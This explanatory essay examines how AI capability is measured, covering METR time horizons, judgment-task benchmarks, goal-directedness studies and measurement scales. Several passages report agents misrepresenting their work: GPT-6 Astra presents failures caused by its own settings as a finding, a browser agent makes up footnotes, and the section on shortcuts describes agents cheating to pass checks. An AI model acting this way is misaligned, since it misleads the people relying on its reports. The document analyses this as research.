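Kwa and colleagues measured AIs released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, had one of 110 minutes. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days.

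The researchers also read samples of failed attempts. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but it gave up too early in 16. Its failures were on harder tasks, because it could do more of the easy ones. The drop in repeated actions is an important improvement, because learning from a failed action matters at least as much for a goal-to-action mapper as writing good code.

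In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 AIs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, the same as with the old collection. For AIs released since 2023, switching to the new collection shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 to 89. These differences came mainly from the new tasks, which cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and considers the new collection better overall, but nobody had specified in advance which tasks it should represent.

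The table gives some of the January estimates, along with one for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

| AI | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

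The top of GPT-4's interval is about four times the bottom, but for Opus 4.6 it is 12 times. METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it, and the collection was running out of tasks that the best AIs couldn't do. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures on the longest tasks, the curve could fall to 50% at almost any point beyond the data.

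Only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more in the January collection had times from people who had done them. By May, METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

In November METR published results from a new collection of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the collection adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the earlier one, and some that are more open-ended. According to figures from The Information, relayed in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

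A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months. But 3.6 months lies between the January figures for the doubling time since 2023 (4.3 months) and since 2024 (2.9 months), so it isn't evidence of a further speed-up during 2026.

### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

METR calculates horizons from human task times that it treats as exact, so any errors in those times affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with uncertain human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons themselves would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then actually be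 17 or 92 hours.

An error of this kind doesn't change the doubling time, because it affects every AI equally. If all the human times are 2.3 times too short, all the horizons are too, and the number of doublings between an old AI and a new one stays the same. Kwa and colleagues made a similar point about the choice of tasks. An easy collection raises every AI's horizon, so they were more confident in the trend than in any single result.

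METR leaves out failed human attempts, but when someone gives up on a task after six hours, that is some evidence that it takes longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, the horizons rose by 28–47%. If this adjustment is right, METR has been underestimating what AIs can do.

METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional and make the trend look slower than it is. Suppose that over 18 months the true horizon rises from 1 hour to 32, which is five doublings, but the times recorded for the harder tasks are half a typical professional's. METR would then measure a rise from 1 hour to 16, or four doublings, and report a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 3.6. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data and has asked METR for it.

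Mistakes and choices in fitting the curve have smaller effects, though these effects grew as the collection ran out of hard tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20%. The January figures in the table above predate that correction.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption using the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from which AIs had completed it, and allowed the effect of each doubling to vary. Overall, human time predicted difficulty well. But between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty for AI hardly increased.

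When an AI's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement can produce a large jump in its horizon. As a made-up example, suppose an AI completes 52% of 3-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, or about 9.5 minutes. If its successor does two percentage points better at both lengths, it completes 50% of the 30-minute tasks, so the horizon roughly triples to 30 minutes. On METR's chart, that looks as large as a jump from 10 hours to 30.

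Nguyen and Fithian therefore conclude that a jump from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Finding a proper scale includes working out whether equal steps in the time horizon ever correspond to equal steps in ability.

To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their curves to some of the tasks and used them to predict results on the others. These predictions were more accurate than the straight-line version's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's 95% intervals. So the finding changes the estimates for older AIs like GPT-4 more than those for the best current ones, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they recommend drawing the same chart of human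 time against AI difficulty for any collection with longer tasks, since nobody can tell in advance whether there is another flat stretch at, say, 20 to 100 hours.

### Clean tasks and newcomers' times

Other critics accept the curve but doubt that the tasks represent ordinary work. METR's tasks have complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. Few real goals come with either. For example, the accounts would show whether someone had met the goal "get this small shop to break even by June", but the goal doesn't come with complete instructions.

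METR largely agrees. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work and says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs. METR has tested whether the trend is slower on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changed while the agent was working. At a given length, AIs did worse on the messier tasks, but they were improving at about the same rate on the messier half as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau.

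This is a fair reply about the rate of progress, but even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, so the comparison leaves out the work that most concerns critics. In later research, METR found that AI agents' performance fell substantially when someone judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The November update includes some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse than people on them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the 80% horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's records of its own research work.

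The choice of people also makes the tasks look longer. METR's contractors are new to the project behind each task, like an employee in the first week. In another experiment, Kwa and colleagues timed both contractors and the code's maintainers on a small number of real changes to METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The AIs did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

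If the same ratio held for longer tasks, an AI with a 40-hour horizon measured by contractors' times would have a horizon of only about 2 to 8 hours measured by maintainers' times. An owner who has run a shop for ten years is like the maintainer, since much of what the owner knows about the suppliers and regular customers isn't written down. Contractors' times are the better measure for someone deciding whether to give a job to an AI or to a freelancer who has never seen the shop.

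### Horizons outside software

The most important objection for a goal-to-action mapper is that nearly all the tasks involve computers, and most involve programming. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large part of the office workforce, when it measures only how well AI does software engineering. Programming may be unusual. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and computers can check the answers, which makes it easy to train AI by rewarding correct ones.

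METR replies that it has applied the method to existing benchmarks in other fields and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differed. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A mapper with a 40-hour horizon in programming might therefore have a horizon of a few minutes in some other kind of work. If running a shop required both kinds of work, the shorter horizon could matter more.

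The critic answered on Transformer that these other benchmarks are not independent evidence. For many of them, annotators guessed how long the tasks would take people, without timing anyone. Their tasks are also unrealistic in much the same ways as METR's, and AI companies train heavily for all of them. If the benchmarks share the same faults, ten similar trends are not much better evidence than one. The reply is strong on realism but weaker on the guessed times, because ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that even quite large errors in human times have little effect on a trend unless the errors grow or shrink with task length.

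The method may not work in some fields, because a horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's researchers found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on tasks that involved understanding videos, and concluded that the horizon was not a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian cite another 2026 study, by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. An AI might draft a long contract that would take a lawyer all day, but fail to notice an empty shelf, which a shopkeeper would spot in a second. A curve fitted to such results would still cross 50% somewhere, but we could infer very little from that point about which tasks the AI could do.

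## Measuring open-ended work and whether the system pursues the goal

Researchers measure time horizons mostly on *verifiable tasks*, whose success someone can check quickly and reliably, often with a program. But many of the things people want done are *judgment tasks*, whose success can be judged only by skilled people or from later events. The aim may be unclear ("make the shop nicer"), and the result may take months to appear and depend on what suppliers, staff and customers decide. Several organizations tried to measure AI on this kind of work in 2026, and their results are considerably less impressive than the time horizons.

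### Why verifiable tasks may flatter AI

AI companies improve their models at programming and mathematics partly through *reinforcement learning*. A model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the successful ones. A program can mark thousands of attempts at a coding problem in an afternoon, but an attempt to make a shop break even by June produces one result after several months, and that result depends partly on the weather. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as another example of work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm.

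Epoch AI found that progress accelerated in programming and mathematics, which fits this explanation. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could easily have missed a change.

Benchmark designers also want tasks that a program can mark quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that this restricts them to clean tasks with a definite end. Tests therefore over-represent the work that training improves most. Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of verifiable tasks and 40% of tasks that need judgment (made-up figures). It would score about 88% on a benchmark where 95% of the tasks are verifiable, but would achieve only 55% of the goals people care about if 30% of those goals are verifiable.

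Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, objects that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI not improving quickly at it. Todd argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow but take longer, and that skills learned on verifiable tasks partly carry over to others. Even if Todd is right about all of this, today's benchmark scores still overstate what AI can do across people's goals.

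### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included judgment tasks related to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a standard METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

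Both findings can be true only if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR. The bar may mark competent work, a lower standard than work METR would adopt. The finding that "none was useful" is evidence of a weakness in the models, but it doesn't measure the gap between them and a working researcher. Researchers often discard many ideas before they keep one, so measuring the gap would require knowing how often METR's own staff come up with a useful design.

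In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Todd describes a similar test, LMCA, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. It measures how closely models' scores match experts' scores on more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Extending the trend since 2023, Todd expects models to match experts in the first half of 2028.

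Using experts' opinions as the answer key makes it possible to mark a judgment task, but a model would lose marks for noticing a flaw that all the experts had missed. The test can therefore show that a model is approaching expert judgment, but it is a poor way to find out whether the model has surpassed it.

Todd gives other examples of progress. One benchmark measures "research taste" by asking a model to design experiments that improve an AI system. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power. Results began improving faster around the start of 2026. On a set of realistic legal tasks from the legal-software company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November.

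These results are good evidence against the idea that AI improves only at programming and mathematics. They are weaker evidence about work that nobody has found a way to score, because building each benchmark required turning a vague skill into a number. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers who worked on the November update, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

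Another approach is to give AI tasks from someone's job. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried agents on three tasks from Ho's work.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about forty comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again. The last task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site and then made up the footnotes.

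Ho found writing an article easier than building the website, but expected AI to take longer to master it. The forecasts in Epoch AI's account give AI an even chance of building the website by late 2027 and of writing the article by around the end of 2028. Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each task, so a more patient user might have got better results.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October. Epoch AI collected tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded six leading models against the requirements it would set for an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

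This doesn't mean that the models completed 65% of the work, because Epoch AI would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all ten only about 1% of the time (0.65^10). Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can do well on most parts of a job and still almost never finish a whole job to the required standard. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements.

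One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would have been hard for a program to catch. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code ran and the numbers were correct, so someone had to understand the purpose of the experiment to see that the conclusion was wrong.

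In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included two newer models that had the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks.

The collection changes as AI improves. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task and now partly automates that step, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing such tasks keeps the test focused on what AI can't yet do, but it also means the average score could stay at 65% for years while AI took over more of the job.

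### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The *Remote Labor Index* covers a wider range of work, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare the AI's files with those a paid professional delivered. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

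According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate rose from 2.5% (6 projects) at the test's release to 15.8% (38 projects) in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 15.8% rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after these results.

Part of the increase came from a better setup. The July agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized the work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. The budget was usually $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5.

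A freelancer as skilled as the original one would score at least 50% on this test if they repeated every project, because judges would prefer the new version about as often as the original and ties count as successes. Fable 5's 15.8% is well short of that, but the gap is much smaller than the gap to 100%.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, about three times as many as the human judges did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, about twice as many. It ranked the models well, so it could still be useful for tracking relative progress. Judging a project properly would have required opening the files in professional software and inspecting them, and agents were still weak at using such software.

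Agents have since improved at this. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

The freelance results also show that time horizons don't make sense for all kinds of work. The models' success rates did not fall on projects that took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly. The models could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they could finish some digital art and programming projects in minutes that would take a person hours.

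AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests it on tasks from a wide range of American jobs. By February, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, and Epoch AI thought Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better. That same month, agents failed Ho's three tasks. Hundreds of experts helped make GDPval realistic, but its tasks are still cleaner and more self-contained than the work that surrounds them in a real job. An agent that writes an excellent sales report when given the right spreadsheet may still be bad at working out which spreadsheet to use.

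*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticizes GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. The researchers' own test has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and finance. They deliberately left out government and real estate. This choice is reasonable for tracking expensive models, since many jobs don't justify the cost of one, but it is less suitable for judging a goal-to-action mapper because it gives no weight to many ordinary goals. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, a weakness that an overall score would hide.

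### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the company's records of the work its researchers give to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

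The kind of work mattered even more than the length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Both are computer work at the same company, so a single success rate for "research" could be misleading.

OpenAI cautions that the increase since March may not come only from better models, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate the improvement if researchers started giving agents harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

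An agent can be valuable without succeeding on its own. In the same report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. A researcher can correct a half-finished result or ask for another attempt. A mapper that must achieve the goal alone gets no such help, so its unaided success rate is the more relevant measure.

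### Naam's comparison

Naam uses OpenAI's figures and similar data from Google to argue that popular charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. The comparison uses 80% horizons. The table gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon for each month, made by drawing METR's kind of curve through that month's two success rates. It treats the two groups of tasks as if they took 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

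| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon (rough estimate) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon (rough estimate) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's own estimates are similar. They imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

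For the benchmark side of the comparison, Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. He uses models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon to relate the two, then extends that relationship to estimate a newer model's horizon from its ECI score alone. Naam also uses the horizons in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast.

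| Source of the benchmark-based 80% horizon | Times OpenAI's internal horizon | Times Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI score of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The first row is better for judging how far benchmarks overstate performance on real work, because it uses the horizons predicted for the models that were doing the internal work. The last row uses the best model available anywhere, which has an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours. Its ratios are about four times larger because they also include the difference between that model and the ones in use at OpenAI and Google.

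Even the ratio of 33 is partly a result of choosing an 80% success threshold. OpenAI's success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so the curve reaches 80% only at very short tasks. If METR's 50% horizons are four to six times its 80% horizons, as Kwa and colleagues found, the same comparison at 50% would give a ratio of roughly 12 to 18.

Which people the AI is compared with probably matters too. METR's times come from contractors, who are much slower than a project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who already know the code, a large part of the gap could come from this difference between the people rather than from any difference in how well the AI performs.

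Naam lists three objections to the comparison. One is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. It would be a poor basis for the conversion if companies had trained newer models to do especially well on benchmarks, for example. Another is that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. That could explain part of the gap between the best model and those at OpenAI and Google, but not the gap for matching models. (Naam has little data from Anthropic, and criticizes the company for publishing less than OpenAI.)

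The third objection is that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there, or to use data it can't access. METR's tasks contain few cases like this, because people have completed most of them. If 20% of the tasks OpenAI's researchers delegated were impossible for anyone, the agents' October success rates on the rest would be about 58% and 44%, and the 80% horizon in the table would rise from 16 minutes to about 44. This would cut Naam's ratio of 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but a 20% share would not explain all of it.

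Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. This depends heavily on the threshold. By the rough estimates above, the 80% horizon barely changed between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. The 80% figures are also well below two hours, the shortest task length in the data behind them, so a small error in the slope could change them a lot.

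### Goals the system has to work out for itself

In all these tests, someone tells the AI what to do, even if the instructions are vague. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives no instructions. An agent plays unfamiliar games one move at a time and has to discover the rules and what counts as winning by trying things and watching what happens.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people who are also new to the game, so it penalizes blind trial and error. If, for example, people finished a level in 20 actions and an agent took 200, the agent would be only a tenth as efficient, but a test that counted only wins would score them equally. Efficiency matters for a real goal when each action uses up money or other resources, as when a shop orders candles to find out whether they sell.

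Scores on this test depend on the settings as well as the model. OpenAI reports that two settings improved GPT-5.6's score and efficiency. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available as it plays, and the other condenses the record when it gets too long. An agent that loses what it has worked out about a game has to work it out again.

ARC-AGI-3 tests something slightly different from goal-to-action mapping, because the agent has to infer the goal, whereas a mapper is given one. But people rarely state their goals completely. Someone who asks for a "nice shop" leaves the agent to work out most of what would satisfy them, so a mapper that needed a precise goal would be of limited use.

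### Lack of skill or failure to pursue the goal

An agent can also fail at a goal it is able to achieve. *Goal-directedness* is how fully a system uses its abilities to pursue the goal it was given. To measure it, a tester first has to find out what the system can do, then compare that with what it does when given the whole job.

Suppose a hypothetical shop agent has to reorder candles. In separate tests, it finds last month's sales 95% of the time, works out the right quantity from those sales 90% of the time, and places the order correctly 98% of the time. It should complete the whole job about 84% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98). If it succeeds only 60% of the time because it often guesses the quantity without looking up the sales, it is using about 71% of its ability, and more training in arithmetic wouldn't help it much.

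*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Everitt and others that took this approach. Everitt and others found that goal-directedness in language models was measurably different from performance and carried over between tasks. However, combining steps may itself be a skill, so an agent that loses track of the sales figure while working out the order might be trying as hard as it can.

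Arghal and colleagues studied the problem in a much simpler world. Their agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a square grid and moved one cell at a time towards a goal. The researchers could calculate the shortest route, so they could tell whether each move was good. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with varying numbers of walls.

The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, as one would expect if it lacked skill. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, doesn't change how hard the task is, and it didn't significantly change the agent's performance either. The agent's moves therefore seemed to depend on where the goal was, rather than on a habit such as preferring to go right.

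The researchers then added objects that could distract the agent. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation for these mistakes, because the agent had just solved a harder version of the task. A shop agent might similarly spend its time gaining social media followers, which often goes along with success, without getting closer to breaking even.

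Another version had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% on the same grids without a key. With about 100 pairs of runs, the difference in success could easily be due to chance.

Arghal and colleagues also recovered a rough map from the model's internal activity, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This can help to separate mistakes caused by an inaccurate map from other mistakes. An agent that has the goal in the wrong place on its internal map may move in the wrong direction while still trying to reach the goal.

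Judging an agent only by its behaviour can also make it look more committed to its goal than it is, because a system with different aims might still follow instructions when doing so served those aims. Navigating a grid is also far simpler than pursuing most goals. The agent could see the whole grid, a set-up the researchers chose partly because even leading models did badly when part of it was hidden, often returning to areas they had already covered.

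### Scores won by shortcuts

Some agents get a passing score without achieving what the person wanted. This can change which of two agents looks better. Suppose one agent passes 80 tasks out of 100, 25 of them by cheating, and another passes 70, only one of them by cheating. The first has the higher score, but it achieved 55 of the goals and the second achieved 69. (These numbers are again made up.)

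A shortcut can be legitimate, such as a quicker way to do a shop's accounts that still gets them right. But if an agent invents a payment to make the books balance, a program that checks only the totals will pass them, even though the shop is no closer to breaking even. The ability to satisfy that check is of little use when success depends on customers.

In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. Someone who looked only at the picture could have accepted the work, but a builder who tried to use the model would have discovered the problem.

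A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that an agent pursues a goal well, since an agent that did nothing would have a cheating rate of zero.

METR's reviewers look for cheating before calculating a horizon, but they may miss some. Missed cheating probably affects the longest tasks most, since an agent that can do a task properly has less reason to cheat. It would therefore make the horizon look longer than it is.

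## Finding a scale on which distance can be measured

Even if testers caught every case of cheating and timed every task correctly, ranking AI systems and people on a set of goals wouldn't show how far apart they are. If people come first, this year's best AI second and last year's third, this year's AI could be almost level with people or decades of work behind them. Measuring the distance requires a scale on which the gaps between scores are meaningful.

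### Order, intervals and ratios

An *ordinal scale* only puts things in order, like the finishing places in a race. On an *interval scale*, one unit always stands for the same amount of the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero on this scale is the freezing point of water. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, and on it 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are about 283 and 293, so 20 degrees is only about 3.5% hotter than 10.

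The claim that one model is better than another needs only an ordinal scale. "Progress is speeding up" compares one year's gain with the next year's, so it needs an interval scale. So does "halfway to human level", even if everyone agrees on the starting point. "Twice as capable" needs a ratio scale, and so does the claim that ability is growing exponentially.

### From a score to an ability

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organization Forethought, argued that AI capability has no good y-axis. A chart of AI progress has to connect test scores to what the test measured, and that to what people care about. Loose connections are enough to rank AI systems, but both connections have to be almost exact to measure the intervals between them.

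If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would say 50% better. To say how much better one person is than another, we need a quantity that we can measure accurately and that is proportional to the ability we care about. Sprinting is one of the rare cases where speed meets both conditions. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional, and so about half as good at sprinting. In football, speed meets only the first condition. A stopwatch measures it very well, but running 10% faster doesn't make anyone a 10% better footballer.

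Games offer a partial solution, because chess ratings can be converted into odds of winning, which have a true zero (always losing). Lewis accepts this as a ratio scale for beating opponents, but doubts that it measures everything we mean by being good at chess. The best engines never lose to a person, largely because they don't make the clear mistakes that lose games, so their odds of winning are effectively infinite. Most goals don't involve beating an opponent, and even when there is one, the odds of winning don't measure the size of the lead. A shop could take more money than its rival in 999 weeks out of 1,000 while being only 2% ahead each time.

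### Benchmarks at the floor and the ceiling

A benchmark score is a ratio scale for the share of questions answered correctly, but it measures ability poorly near 0% and near 100%. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI built from research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks. When the test launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. GPT-5 Pro then reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

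A score of 5% on the 48 problems then in use means solving two or three, and two models that both scored zero could have had very different abilities. A score of 97.6% leaves about one problem unsolved, so even a much stronger successor could hardly score higher, which is called *saturation*.

The problems also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A model that gives the right answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the highest achievable score on the old set was probably below 100%. Some of the rise from 38% to 97.6% may therefore come from the revision.

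On a harder test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only two of 68 problems, or 3%. Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems that no one had solved by August 2026. To pass, an AI has to prove or disprove a conjecture in a form that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. The score alone might make the model look bad at mathematics, because it doesn't reflect the fact that mathematicians had solved none of the 68 when the test was put together.

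A single new model can also raise a benchmark score from below 10% to almost 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games and no instructions, OpenAI reports 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which came out about two months later. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The improvement is real, but the size of the jump in score depends on how hard the designers made the games. With a wider range of difficulty, the older model might have scored 40% and the newer one 70%.

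Even in the middle of the range, equal increases in success rate can differ in value. Lewis contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific discoveries. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 90% of the time is no more useful than one that does so 50% of the time, and nearly all the value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a major discovery on 1% of its attempts would be transformative. Goals range between these cases, so a rise from 50% to 60% in average success could be worth very little or a great deal.

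### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Naam used to estimate time horizons, gets round saturation by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The *slope* α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. METR's curve for time horizons has the same shape.

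Epoch AI estimates all the values of C, D and α together, choosing those that best fit the full set of results. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests as long as other models link those tests, much as two chess players who have never met can have comparable ratings because they have faced some of the same opponents.

The table uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. The first three rows are Epoch AI's, and the last two come from putting higher ECI values into the formula.

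| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
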